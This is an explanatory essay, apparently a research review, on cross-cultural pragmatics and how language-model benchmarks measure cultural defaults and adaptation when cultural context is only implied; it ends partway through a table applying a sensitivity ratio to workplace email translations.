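# Cross-cultural pragmatics and large language models: do benchmarks of well-specified tasks miss behaviour under weak cues?

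## Pragmatics, culture and the usual way of testing language models

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people mean and how they choose to say it. Cross-cultural pragmatics compares how people in different cultures perform and interpret acts such as requests, refusals and apologies. Both subjects matter for evaluating large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A worker in Osaka and a worker in Ohio can ask an assistant for the same email to a supervisor and need quite different ones. Either may forget to explain the local conventions or see no reason to.

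Most tests of language models leave out cases where the cultural context is only implied. The test item names the country, or it specifies the task so fully that only one answer can be right. This is the argument for evaluating how models behave when the context is implied as well as when it is stated.

### What speakers leave out

In the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She implies that she is not going, although her sentence doesn't mention the party. Alan infers this from her words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and the background knowledge that going to Paul's party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have meant only that she was going to work. And if she had added that she might be able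 to leave early, she would no longer have implied that she was not going to the party.

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study such cases systematically, and he coined the term *implicature* for them. He explained them in his 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation*, starting from the idea that talk is cooperative. Hearers assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the moment requires. When a reply seems not to meet one of these expectations, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make it fit. Barb's remark about work answers Alan's question about the party only if work is keeping her away, so he takes her to mean that it is.

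Grice also put a condition on the speaker. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* quotes his definition, whose last clause requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out the missing thought, "or grasp intuitively" that it is needed. Barb can leave the refusal unsaid because she expects Alan to infer it. A listener who did not know the habit of declining by mentioning another engagement might miss the refusal.

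Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, used a word game to study how players' backgrounds affect pragmatic inference. One player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board it points to. In their example, the clue giver has "fall" and "drop" in mind and offers "slip", but the partner thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check". The researchers recorded 794 games by 153 players, along with the players' demographics, personalities and moral and political views, and trained language models to predict the moves with and without that information. It improved some predictions slightly. With all the background information, the word overlap between T5's predicted clues and the actual ones rose from 23.9 to 26.3 on a 100-point scale. Another model, BART, predicted clues less well when given only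 the players' age, country of origin and whether English was their native language. Shaikh and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that, outside studies of politeness, sarcasm and irony, researchers modelling pragmatics had paid little attention to culture.

### One request, two cultures

Linguists compare cultures through *speech acts*, the things people do by speaking, such as asking a favour, refusing an invitation or apologising. According to Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, cultural norms set how much politeness, directness and mitigation people expect in each act. Politeness has much to do with protecting "face", the public self-image people try to keep up. Directness is how bluntly the speaker states the intention. "I'm asking you to clean the kitchen" is direct, while "You've been busy here, haven't you?" only hints at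 the request. Mitigation softens the act, for example with a phrase such as "I was wondering if", a reason or an apology in advance.

Tenzer and colleagues asked American employees to write sample workplace emails. In one, the writer addresses the supervisor by first name, hopes the day is going well, and asks directly for more time to finish a report ("I'm writing to request a two-day extension") because a dashboard that a colleague maintains is out of date. The writer then apologises for any inconvenience, thanks the supervisor and signs with a first name. Under the Japanese conventions that the study describes, the writer would use the supervisor's family name and job title (*Satō-buchō*, for a department head called Satō), begin and end with set phrases of courtesy, leave out most pronouns and sign with a full name. When Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, translate the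 email with detailed instructions on Japanese etiquette, it also added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly", so the writer admits to a shortcoming before making the request, rather than just explaining that the dashboard was out of date.

Contrasts like this are generalisations about groups, and the groups do not match languages exactly. CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a teaching page from a language centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises a comparison that Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain published in 1984. Speakers of Australian English made the least direct requests of all the groups compared, which included speakers of American English, Hebrew, Canadian French and Argentinian Spanish. About 90% of the Australian requests were indirect, most of them in routine forms such as "could you" and "would you mind". CARLA points out that this does not make Australians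 more polite than the others. But because English speakers differ in this way, the language of a message in English does not show how direct a reply its writer would find normal.

In a 1983 article on cross-cultural pragmatic failure, the linguist Jenny Thomas drew the standard distinction between two ways such exchanges go wrong. In *pragmalinguistic failure*, a speaker chooses wording that carries a different force in the other language. An example from Tenzer and colleagues fits this description. A Japanese employee, asked whether a report will be ready by five, signals hesitation by replying that it is possible, and a word-for-word translation turns the hesitation into something close to a yes. In *sociopragmatic failure*, the wording may be good English or Japanese, but the speaker has misjudged the social situation, such as how much rank matters or how large a favour is. *Sociopragmatic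 failure revisited*, a study of contact between Brazilians and Americans, describes an email to someone in a position of power. The writer asks what a third person said, then asks "Will she allow me to take sociolinguistics?", and closes with a thank-you and an initial. The recipient found the email discourteous because the writer had asked so directly and ignored the difference in power.

Thomas granted that the line between the two failures is fuzzy in places, but the distinction is still useful for thinking about assistants because avoiding each failure takes different information. A model that knows Japanese well can use that knowledge to avoid a misleading phrase, but to judge how humble an email should be, it also needs to know who is writing to whom, and a user may leave that out.

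### Three things a test can measure

A test of cultural competence can measure whether a model knows a cultural fact, understands an implied meaning, or adapts its own speech. Success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Facts about a culture are the easiest to test. Suppose an item asks how an employee in Japan usually addresses a department head in an email, and the correct answer is the family name with the job title. The item has to name Japan because the question has no single answer without the country. A task like this, which states everything needed to identify the right answer, is *well-specified*. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test items on which researchers compare models. Those about culture usually take this form, which is sensible for testing knowledge. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) contrast this kind of testing with their own work in *VakyArth*, which examines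 whether models can reason about what a speaker implies. Knowing facts about the speaker's country is not enough for that.

The deadline email required GPT-4.5 to adapt its own speech, which is called *pragmatic adaptation*. In such tasks the model produces the wording itself, and researchers judge whether its content or manner suits the people involved. A model that knows a norm does not always follow it. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment with six open-source models in a simulated social world with five cultures. The smaller models could infer and recognise a norm and still fail to act on it.

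### Choosing among interpretations

Tests of implied meaning usually supply the candidate interpretations. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, assembled 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, on eight phenomena that include irony, metaphor and indirect requests. In one item, Lenny is saying goodbye to his date, Bianka, and asks where she lives. She replies, "I live on the moon." The model has to choose among four explanations: Bianka does not want Lenny to know her address, she is an alien, she is uneducated, or she is trying to make him angry. Bianka has refused to answer by giving a reply that does not fit the question. Because the refusal is one of the listed options, the item does not test whether the model would infer it unaided.

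The best of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, averaged about 93% in both languages. Even on the hardest items, which used dialogue from an American and a Chinese sitcom, it beat the average of ten native speakers in five of six comparisons. This kind of test therefore leaves little room to measure further improvement in a strong model. All eight models did worse on the sitcom dialogue than on short scenarios written for testing, and their errors tended to be literal readings. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors, compared with 15% of people's errors. Models from developers working mainly in English scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while models of Chinese origin scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese.

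This work shows that scores shift when the setting changes and the skill supposedly stays the same, but it doesn't compare stated with unstated cultural context. Cao and colleagues also concede that a list of options narrows the possible interpretations, so a good score may not reflect an ability to recover the meaning without help.

*VakyArth* provides some evidence on how much the list helps. Native speakers wrote its 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. One Hindi example closely resembles Barb's reply. A woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try"), which Hindi speakers recognise as a polite no, but the models predicted that she meant to attend. In another, a customer in a clothes shop hears several prices and asks for "beech wala" ("the middle one"), meaning the suit with the middle price, 5,000 rupees. Several models went by the order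 in which the prices were mentioned and chose the suit at 3,000.

Singh and colleagues used three formats. Models chose among four interpretations, translated text into English, or read a passage and labelled a statement as following from it, contradicting it or neither. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of five models overall, scored 86% on multiple choice and 43% on labelling, even though random guessing would score higher on labelling (a third) than on multiple choice (a quarter). Every model did worse at labelling than at multiple choice in every language.

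The comparison is imperfect because labelling also requires the model to treat a figure of speech as contradicting its literal reading, which is a difficulty in itself. When "contradicts" was the right label, the models answered "follows" 54% of the time. The multiple-choice errors also favoured the literal reading, which accounted for 59% of wrong answers, compared with the third expected by chance. All five models were open-weight, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to the leading commercial assistants. The drop between formats is the more interesting result because it suggests that a list of readings does part of the interpretation for the model.

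The wording of a question in a culture benchmark usually makes clear which culture it is about. The instructions in a pragmatics benchmark usually make clear that an utterance needs interpreting, even when only the language indicates the culture, as in *VakyArth*. An ordinary conversation may make neither clear. For example, a user might write that four guests have accepted and that Priya said "dekhte hain, try karungi", then ask how many chairs to put out. The right number depends on how Hindi speakers decline invitations, which the user has not asked about. This is an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out something the right answer depends on.

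### A scale of cue strength

A *cue* is anything in a conversation or its setting that is evidence of which conventions the user expects. Priya's words are a cue, and so is the language a user writes in. Cues differ in how much they leave the model to infer. The deadline email can illustrate six strengths of cue, from a request that gives almost no indication of the expected conventions to one that states them in full.

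| Strength of cue | What the user provides |
|---|---|
| No cue | "Help me ask my supervisor for two more days on a report," in English |
| Language alone | The same sentence in Japanese |
| One culturally specific word | The English sentence, with "my *buchō*" in place of "my supervisor" |
| Situational detail | The English sentence, with a remark that the supervisor must stamp the report with a personal seal |
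| Self-description | The English sentence, after "I'm Japanese and I work for a Japanese firm" |
| Direct instruction | "Write it the way a Japanese employee would write to a department head" |

The top row contains one faint cue, the use of English. A model given nothing more must rely on a *default*, which is whatever it assumes or does when no cue points either way. The middle rows are only roughly in order. A personal seal would also suit an office in Taiwan, whereas *buchō* points firmly to Japan, so a single word can be a stronger cue than a detail of the situation.

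Language, a telling word and a situational detail are all forms of *weak cueing*, in which the relevant context is only implied. The last two rows are forms of *explicit specification*, in which the user names the culture, the place or the manner of answering. These two forms are not equivalent, because a user who mentions being Japanese has named a culture without asking for a particular kind of answer, and may be writing to a supervisor in Toronto.

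*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) sets a precedent for varying the strength of cultural cues within one experiment. Its conversations start with a neutral version, then add a growing number of implicit cues, and end with a version that states the user's background.

Tenzer and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the same five emails to translate under three prompts, so their study can also be placed along the scale. The barest prompt asked only for a translation into Japanese. A fuller one explained that a subordinate in the United States was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitably respectful tone. The fullest added the relevant conventions, including job titles, set phrases and frequent apologies. Forms of address changed with each prompt. The model kept first names and attached the general honorific *-san* or *-sama* under the barest prompt,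 switched to family names under the second, and used job titles and signed with a full name under the fullest. By contrast, pronouns nearly disappeared under all three prompts, as Japanese usage requires, and the level of directness barely changed.

The evidence comes from only five emails and one model. The fullest prompt also contained much of the answer, so success there tests whether a model follows instructions more than what it would have thought of by itself. Still, the uneven results are a reason to score features of manner separately, because a single mark for "cultural fit" would have hidden that forms of address responded to stronger cues and directness did not.

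### The argument for testing both conditions

With these terms in place, the argument takes three premises.

1. Users often leave their cultural context unstated.
2. A model's performance under explicit specification does not reliably show its performance under weak cueing.
3. For some weak cues, evaluators can tell better responses from worse ones and score them.

Therefore, evaluations should measure performance under both conditions.

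Each premise rules out a different reason for leaving weak cues out of a test. If users nearly always explained where they were and what they wanted, weak cues would rarely occur. If the difference between scores under explicit specification and scores under weak cues (the *explicit-implicit gap*) were always small or always the same, the first score would predict the second, and a second test would add expense but no information. And if nobody could tell a good response to a faint hint from a bad one, the test could not be scored. The first premise needs records of what users write, the second needs experiments that vary only the cue, and the third needs some agreement among people who know the culture about which responses are better.

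The third premise covers only *some* weak cues, which is all the argument needs. A model may be unable to tell from a message in Spanish whether the user is from Mexico or Spain, and a fair scoring scheme might then accept several answers. The conclusion concerns what evaluators should measure, and it does not imply that an assistant should act on every hint. A test with weak cues could give full marks to a model that asks which convention the user wants, or that keeps to its default when the hint is too weak.

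The argument also has the unstated premise that people run evaluations to learn how a model will behave in use. Someone who only wants to know a model's *capability* (what it can do when suitably prompted), rather than its *propensity* (what it tends to do unprompted), could accept all three numbered premises and still be satisfied with tests that name the country.

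## What models assume when language is the only clue to place

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. If the question is about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the colour of most pumpkins there. The model had learned the fact about Japan, but a question in Japanese was not enough to bring it out. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the "explicit–implicit localization gap" and sets out to measure it. The paper borrows the pumpkin example from research on bilingual speakers, who make the opposite mistake. Japanese people learning English often say that pumpkins are green, but say orange when the question is about America.

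### Four ways to ask the same question

Their test has nearly 12,000 items about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each item offers two answers, usually one American and one from another country. For example, the choices for "In which city do I most likely live?" are Chicago and Istanbul, and the choices for a question about the most common alcoholic drink "around here" are rakı and whiskey. The researchers varied the language of the question and whether it stated the country, giving four versions of every item.

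| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | The question alone | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| **Turkish** | The question alone, in Turkish | The same statement and question, in Turkish |

The gap is the difference between two of these cells:

gap = P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | local-language question, country not stated)

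The study reports that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, gave 91.3% Turkish answers when the country was stated and 56.0% when it was not, a difference of 35.3 percentage points. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so asking the question in Turkish hardly worked as a cue for this model.

Most of the gaps across seven models were above 10 points. The largest was 68 points, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya on Bengali, although its developers designed it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller average gaps, with a drop from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B.

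The formula compares an English question that states the country with a Turkish question that doesn't, so it changes both the language and the information given. A model that reads Turkish badly would show a gap even if it always assumed that people writing in Turkish live in Turkey. Comparing Turkish questions that state the country with Turkish questions that don't would be cleaner. Some of the items are also odd things to ask. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of a similar set about the user's name. The analysis includes these refusals, so part of GPT-4o's gap comes from its reluctance to guess where a stranger lives, which is not really a cultural failing. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2026, but all its models date from 2024.

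The results for English suggest that these models don't simply assume everyone is American. In a harder version with five options, one for each country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to English questions 22% of the time when no country was stated, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 85% of the time when the user claimed to live in the United States. If the model simply assumed an American user, it would have scored well in English in both cases.

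### What one word adds, and what naming the country costs

Veselovsky and colleagues also put a single word before the question, chosen at random from four for each country. For Turkey the words were *baklava*, *Istanbul*, *lira* and *nazar* (a charm against the evil eye). The gap fell sharply in every model and language. So a word associated with a country is a much stronger cue than the language of the message, at least when it is placed prominently at the start of the prompt. The size of the effect is less certain, since "Istanbul" is also the right answer to some of the city questions.

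Stating the country outright worked best for accuracy, but it made longer responses to the same task more alike. The researchers gave the models 24 open-ended writing tasks, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 responses to each. GPT-4o compared the responses in pairs and judged them more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country, but also more faithful to the culture. For Gemma 2 9B, the stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 in Turkish and from 0.008 to 0.403 in English. No one from the cultures concerned rated the texts, and the researchers call for a study that asks them.

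The recipe task shows that a model can default to a place unconnected to the language of the request. When no country was stated, Gemma answered an English request for "a local dish" with ribollita, a Tuscan bread soup. With an American context, it offered shrimp and grits and called the dish "distinctly American".

The researchers then looked for a way to get local answers without naming the country. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They took prompts that stated the country and matching prompts that didn't, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result is a *steering vector*, which captures the difference that stating the country makes inside the model:

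v = mean(h | country stated) − mean(h | country not stated)

While the model answered a new question, the researchers replaced the activations at one layer, h, with h + αv, where α scales the vector v. With a vector made from questions in Turkish, Gemma's share of Turkish answers rose from 56% to 70%, still well below the 91% it reached when the country was stated. A vector made only from questions about names worked about as well on questions about food and customs.

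More surprisingly, a vector averaged over the four other countries, with no Turkish examples, raised the Turkish share to 68%. The vector could be making the model answer for whatever place the language suggests, or just avoid the American option. To distinguish between these, the researchers repeated the test with five options, and the Turkish share still rose from 29% to 44%.

Steering can miss the intended culture, though. Asked in English for a traditional dance, Gemma with the Turkish vector described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it gave Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Still, in most languages the steered texts were less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than texts written with the country stated. The exceptions were French for stereotyping and Turkish for faithfulness.

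A related experiment helps explain why language is such a weak cue. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer at a time, to see which layers made the local answer likely. The same layers, roughly 23 to 30, did so whether the copied prompt stated the country or only used its language. Gemma seems to process both cues in much the same place, but language had a smaller effect.

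### Questions with a different answer in each country

Asking a model to choose between Chicago and Istanbul doesn't show what it would say without those options. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested models without options, using LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the *locale*, meaning a country or region with its own laws, units and conventions. Examples include "What is the national emergency phone number?", "When does the fiscal year start?" and "Who was the first minister of defense?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the answers for 49 locales. The 32 models received only the question, so its language was the only clue to the place.

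The study's measure of US bias subtracts the frequency of American answers that one would expect by coincidence from the frequency observed:

US bias = observed share of responses containing the US answer − expected share

The second term, the expected share, is needed because other countries often have the same answer as the United States. A model that gives the legal drinking age as 21 when asked in Indonesian has given the American answer, but 21 is also the correct answer for Indonesia. Suppose that 911 is the emergency number in 6 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so the expected share is 6/20, or 0.3. A model that answers "911" in Spanish has an observed share of 1 and scores 0.7 on this question, while a model that answers only "112", the number in Spain, has an observed share of 0 and scores −0.3. The researchers average these scores over the questions in each language, and then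 over the 11 languages other than English.

About 50% of the models' responses gave American answers, compared with the 26% that coincidence would predict. This difference, a bias of 0.24, is an average across models, which ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The bias also varied by subject. On questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the date of the constitution, 41% of answers were American, compared with an expected 10%. On questions of law, the share was 59%, close to the expected 54%.

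### When is an American answer a mistake?

The measure counts a response as American if it contains the American answer anywhere, even in a list, though a list may be the best reply to an ambiguous question. Mor-Lan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by sorting the responses into types.

| Type | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer accompanies a correct local one | 17.5% | In Korean, the country's calling code: "Korea: +82, US/Canada: +1, Japan: +81" |
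| Selection: the model prefers an answer that is valid in some of the language's locales and in the US | 8.7% | In Spanish, the emergency number: "911" |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | In French, the signing of the constitution: September 17, 1787 |

In another 1.4% of responses, the model explained the local answer by contrasting it with the United States. Most of the remaining American answers were coincidental matches.

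Erasure is clearly a mistake. A French speaker who asks about "the constitution" could be in France, Haiti or Mali, but is unlikely to mean the American one. Selection is harder to judge. "911" is right for a user in Mexico but wrong for one in Spain, and the benchmark includes the United States among its Spanish-speaking locales. The Korean reply, classed as an intrusion, seems reasonable, since the question was "What is my international phone code?" and the model had no information about where the user was. It labelled each code with its country, so a reader in Seoul can find the right one immediately.

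Lists also inflate the score, because the expected share is a fair baseline for a single answer but too low for a list. In the Spanish example, a model that lists every emergency number used in Spanish-speaking countries will include 911. This adds 0.7 to the score, as much as answering only "911" would. The measure covers only answers from the language's own locales and the United States, so it cannot show whether British or Japanese answers appear as often as American ones.

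This problem affects the study's most striking comparison, between base models and instruction-tuned ones. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests as an assistant. In every family tested, the instruction-tuned version showed more US bias and gave more answers per question. The more the number of answers increased, the more US bias increased (a correlation of 0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches models to offer variety, and that models add American answers to provide it. That may be so, but longer lists could also contain more American answers simply because they contain more answers of every kind. Counting how often other foreign countries appear in the same lists would help to decide between these explanations.

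A model can earn a low bias score by localising well or by giving no definite answer, which might mean a sensible question back to the user or an evasive reply. The judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18% of responses, with rates from 5% to 51% across models. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same when the researchers excluded these responses, so non-answers don't account for most of the differences.

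They also repeated the test with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors (a correlation of 0.49, and 0.64 among models that were right more than 70% of the time). The researchers take this as a sign that the preference for American answers persists as models improve. But that share can rise even as American errors become rarer. If a weak model makes 40 errors, 8 of them American, and a strong one makes 10, 4 of them American, the share doubles from 20% to 40% while the number of American errors halves. The result is some evidence of which mistakes are hardest to remove, but weak evidence of how often a user who names the country will wrongly get an American answer.

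### Countries that share a language

Even a model with no American leaning would have to choose among the 20 Spanish-speaking locales in LocQA. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

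Population explains a good part of this. On a scale where 1 means that a locale appears as often as its share of the recorded answers would predict, a tenfold increase in speakers goes with a gain of 0.19. Mor-Lan and colleagues treat equal representation of locales as neutral, which is a reasonable standard of fairness between countries but a poor one for guessing where a particular user is. If a model could give only one answer and was designed to be right for as many Spanish speakers as possible, it would give the answer that covered the most people, and Bolivians would do even worse. To be fair to Bolivians, the model would have to list several answers or ask where the user is, and the US-bias measure penalises any list that includes the American answer. Whether an assistant should guess, list or ask is a separate question from what it does by default.

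### When the model has to choose a place

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and used translations to ask each one in 24 languages. The prompt left the place blank, with an instruction to choose one. Another model then recorded which countries each answer mentioned.

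Between 43% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were about countries where the language is official. The rest were mostly about Japan or the United States. Japan was the most common foreign country in five of the eight models and the United States in two, with a tie in the eighth. References to Japan were most frequent in English, where the eight models mentioned it 2,893 times in response to 10,560 questions. Answers in languages with little training data were more often about countries where the language is official. In Assamese, for example, 83% of references were to India.

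These results complicate the idea of a general American default, but they measure something different from LocQA. A model told to pick a place for a question about traditional dances is choosing an example, and Japan is a good source of examples, so the choice doesn't show where the model assumes the user lives. The instruction also made clear that the answer depended on a place, which a model has to infer from an ordinary question. Given that instruction, language steered most models towards the right countries, which is consistent with the low rate of erasure in LocQA.

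Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models, in English only. After tuning, most models mentioned more countries but concentrated more of their answers on a few, especially Japan and the United States. The researchers could trace when this change happened in the OLMo models, whose developers release versions from each stage of training. In OLMo 2 7B, a score for how evenly the references were spread fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses, and barely changed after that. The comparison is imperfect because base models had to complete a sentence, while tuned models answered a question. But two studies with different questions have now found that a model's defaults change when developers turn it into an assistant, which suggests examining the examples they use to train it.

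Defaults about values and norms are harder to identify, because they can't be checked against a fact such as an emergency number. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates of social norms with survey data from 90 societies. When the researchers left out the name of the society, each model's answers resembled its own estimates for the United States, which may not match what Americans told the survey. Asking in a local language sometimes made a model's estimates differ more between societies, but did not reliably make them more accurate.

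*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that five of eight models came closest to the United States on a set of value dimensions when the prompt named no culture. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and DeepSeek's Chinese models were further from China than any other models were. The comparison included only six countries, so the closest country is only a rough description of a model's values, and the Iranian result is a reason not to read much into the match.

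Some defaults have probably weakened over time. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003, in several languages, about films. Its list in French began with *Forrest Gump*, *The Godfather* and *Back to the Future*, and included no French films. Those films are popular in France too, so the list is not absurd, but it differs greatly from the 2026 results, in which over half of the places mentioned in French were French-speaking.

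### Does poor language skill hide local knowledge?

All of this assumes that a model which fails in Turkish has failed to take the hint. It might just be worse at Turkish. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated skill in a language from access to local knowledge through it. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some of the questions were about general subjects, so a lower score in Telugu than in English on those shows a weakness in Telugu. The rest concerned local culture, where the same weakness applies but the local language might also make the relevant knowledge easier to reach. Subtraction isolates that second effect:

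knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

The researchers measured ability on a log-odds scale, which allows for differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions. For Telugu and Nepali together, ability was 0.27 lower than in English on cultural questions and 1.22 lower on general ones, so the knowledge gap was 1.22 − 0.27 = 0.95 in favour of the local language. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali would be about 41% for a general question and about 64% for a cultural one. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

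Translation could account for some of that advantage. The general questions come from a collection that began in English, and the cultural ones from local exams and benchmarks. Any loss in translation would therefore make the general questions harder in Telugu and the cultural ones harder in English, and both effects would increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, which should limit the effect. A larger problem with applying these results to defaults is that every cultural question named the country at the start, so the results show what a model knows about India when it has been told that India is the subject.

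The finding weakens one part of Veselovsky and colleagues' case. Their formula compares an English question with a local-language one, so the gap it measures includes any weakness the model has in the local language. Much of Aya's 68-point gap in Bengali could come from poor Bengali. The single-word test is better evidence, because adding *lira* or *Istanbul* before a Turkish question narrowed the gap without improving the model's Turkish.

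Poor language skill is also a less plausible explanation for how the strongest models behave. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compared models' opinions with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found no consistent relation between a model's skill in a language and its agreement with that language's speakers. Agreement rose with skill in Google's Gemma models, but not across all the model families tested.

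A model may lack the local fact. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) found that models did better on questions drawn from English Wikipedia articles, or from knowledge that had spread into English, than on questions whose subject had no English article. The researchers acknowledge that the second kind may simply be harder. Their exact-match scoring also exaggerated the failures. It marked 79 of GPT-5's 108 answers to questions from Japanese sources as wrong, but many of those differed from the expected answer only in translation or in the Latin spelling of Japanese names.

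Missing knowledge or weak language skills could produce an erasure in LocQA, since a model that hasn't learned when Mali adopted its constitution may give a date it has learned instead. Neither can produce an intrusion, because a model that replies in Korean with "+82" and then adds "+1" has interpreted the question correctly and produced the Korean answer.

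## How much models change their manner of speaking when culture is only implied

Unlike the correctness of an emergency number, the deference of an email to a supervisor is a matter of degree, so researchers studying manner have to measure how much it changes with context. In *Do LLMs Use Cultural Knowledge Without Being Told?*, Nasim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 60 scenarios in five languages, including Hindi and Urdu, and compared three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt added no cultural context, an explicit one stated the culture, and an implicit one only hinted at it. The researchers scored the responses on 12 features, including how a response treats authority, whether it puts the individual or the group first, and how much it hedges.

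### A ratio of two shifts

Their measure, Pragmatic Context Sensitivity (PCS), divides the effect of the hint by the effect of stating the culture outright:

PCS = (implicit score − neutral score) / (explicit score − neutral score)

Suppose, for example, that a model's responses score 2.0 for deference under the neutral prompt, 2.6 under the implicit one and 5.0 under the explicit one. The hint added 0.6 points and the explicit statement added 3.0, so PCS is 0.6/3.0, or 0.2. A PCS of 0 would mean that the hint had no effect, and a PCS of 1 would mean that it had as much effect as stating the culture.

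The average PCS was 0.196, so hints changed how the models spoke about a fifth as much as explicit statements did. The figure was higher for authority (0.299) and lower for individual-versus-group framing (0.120). This may be because a job title is enough to hint at rank, while a single word seldom shows a preference for putting the group first.

A hint about authority had about two and a half times the relative effect of a hint about group framing, so a model's score with explicit cues gives only a rough idea of how it responds to a hint. This variation is a stronger reason than the average effect for evaluators to test both explicit and implied cues.

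### Where the ratio breaks down

PCS becomes unstable when the explicit prompt has little effect. In the invented example, if chance raised the implicit score by 0.1, PCS would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. If the explicit score were 2.2 instead of 5.0 and the implicit score were 2.1, PCS would be 0.5, and the same error would double it to 1.0. Researchers can leave such cases out of the average, but the average then excludes the features on which naming the culture made little difference.

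The sign of PCS can also be misleading. Stating the culture reduced hedging in Nasim and colleagues' experiment, so the denominator was negative. Suppose hedging scores 4.0 under the neutral prompt and 3.0 under the explicit one. If a hint lowers it to 3.8, PCS is 0.2, the same as in the deference example, although the model has moved in the opposite direction. If a hint raises it to 4.2, PCS is −0.2. When people in the culture hedge more than the model does by default, this apparent failure is a shift in the right direction, and the error lies in the model's response to the explicit instruction.

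A deeper problem is that the measure compares a model with itself. A PCS of 1 means that the model responds to a hint as it does to an instruction, but the instructed response may be a caricature, since naming a country tends to make responses more stereotyped. If native speakers would choose 3.5 in the earlier example, with its deference scores of 2.0, 5.0 and 2.6, then the implicit response (2.6) is 0.9 points too low and the explicit one (5.0) is 1.5 points too high. The ideal PCS would be 0.5, and the implicit response would be the better one despite its low PCS. Without ratings from native speakers, nobody can tell this case from one in which 5.0 is right.

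The average of 0.196 is therefore good evidence that these models respond much less to hints than to instructions, but weaker evidence that they respond too little to hints.

### The same formula applied to real emails

Tenzer and colleagues did ask native speakers about their Japanese translations of workplace emails. The middle prompt of their three describes the reader explicitly, so it is a stronger cue than Nasim and colleagues' hints. But the design is otherwise similar, and Tenzer and colleagues published counts for each feature of the emails. The last column below applies the PCS formula to those counts, with the middle prompt in place of the hint.

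| Feature, counted across five emails | English original | Bare prompt | Reader described | Etiquette explained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Intensifiers, mostly of thanks or regret | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Honorific passive (a verb form that softens a request) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
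| Apology before an imposition | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | none |

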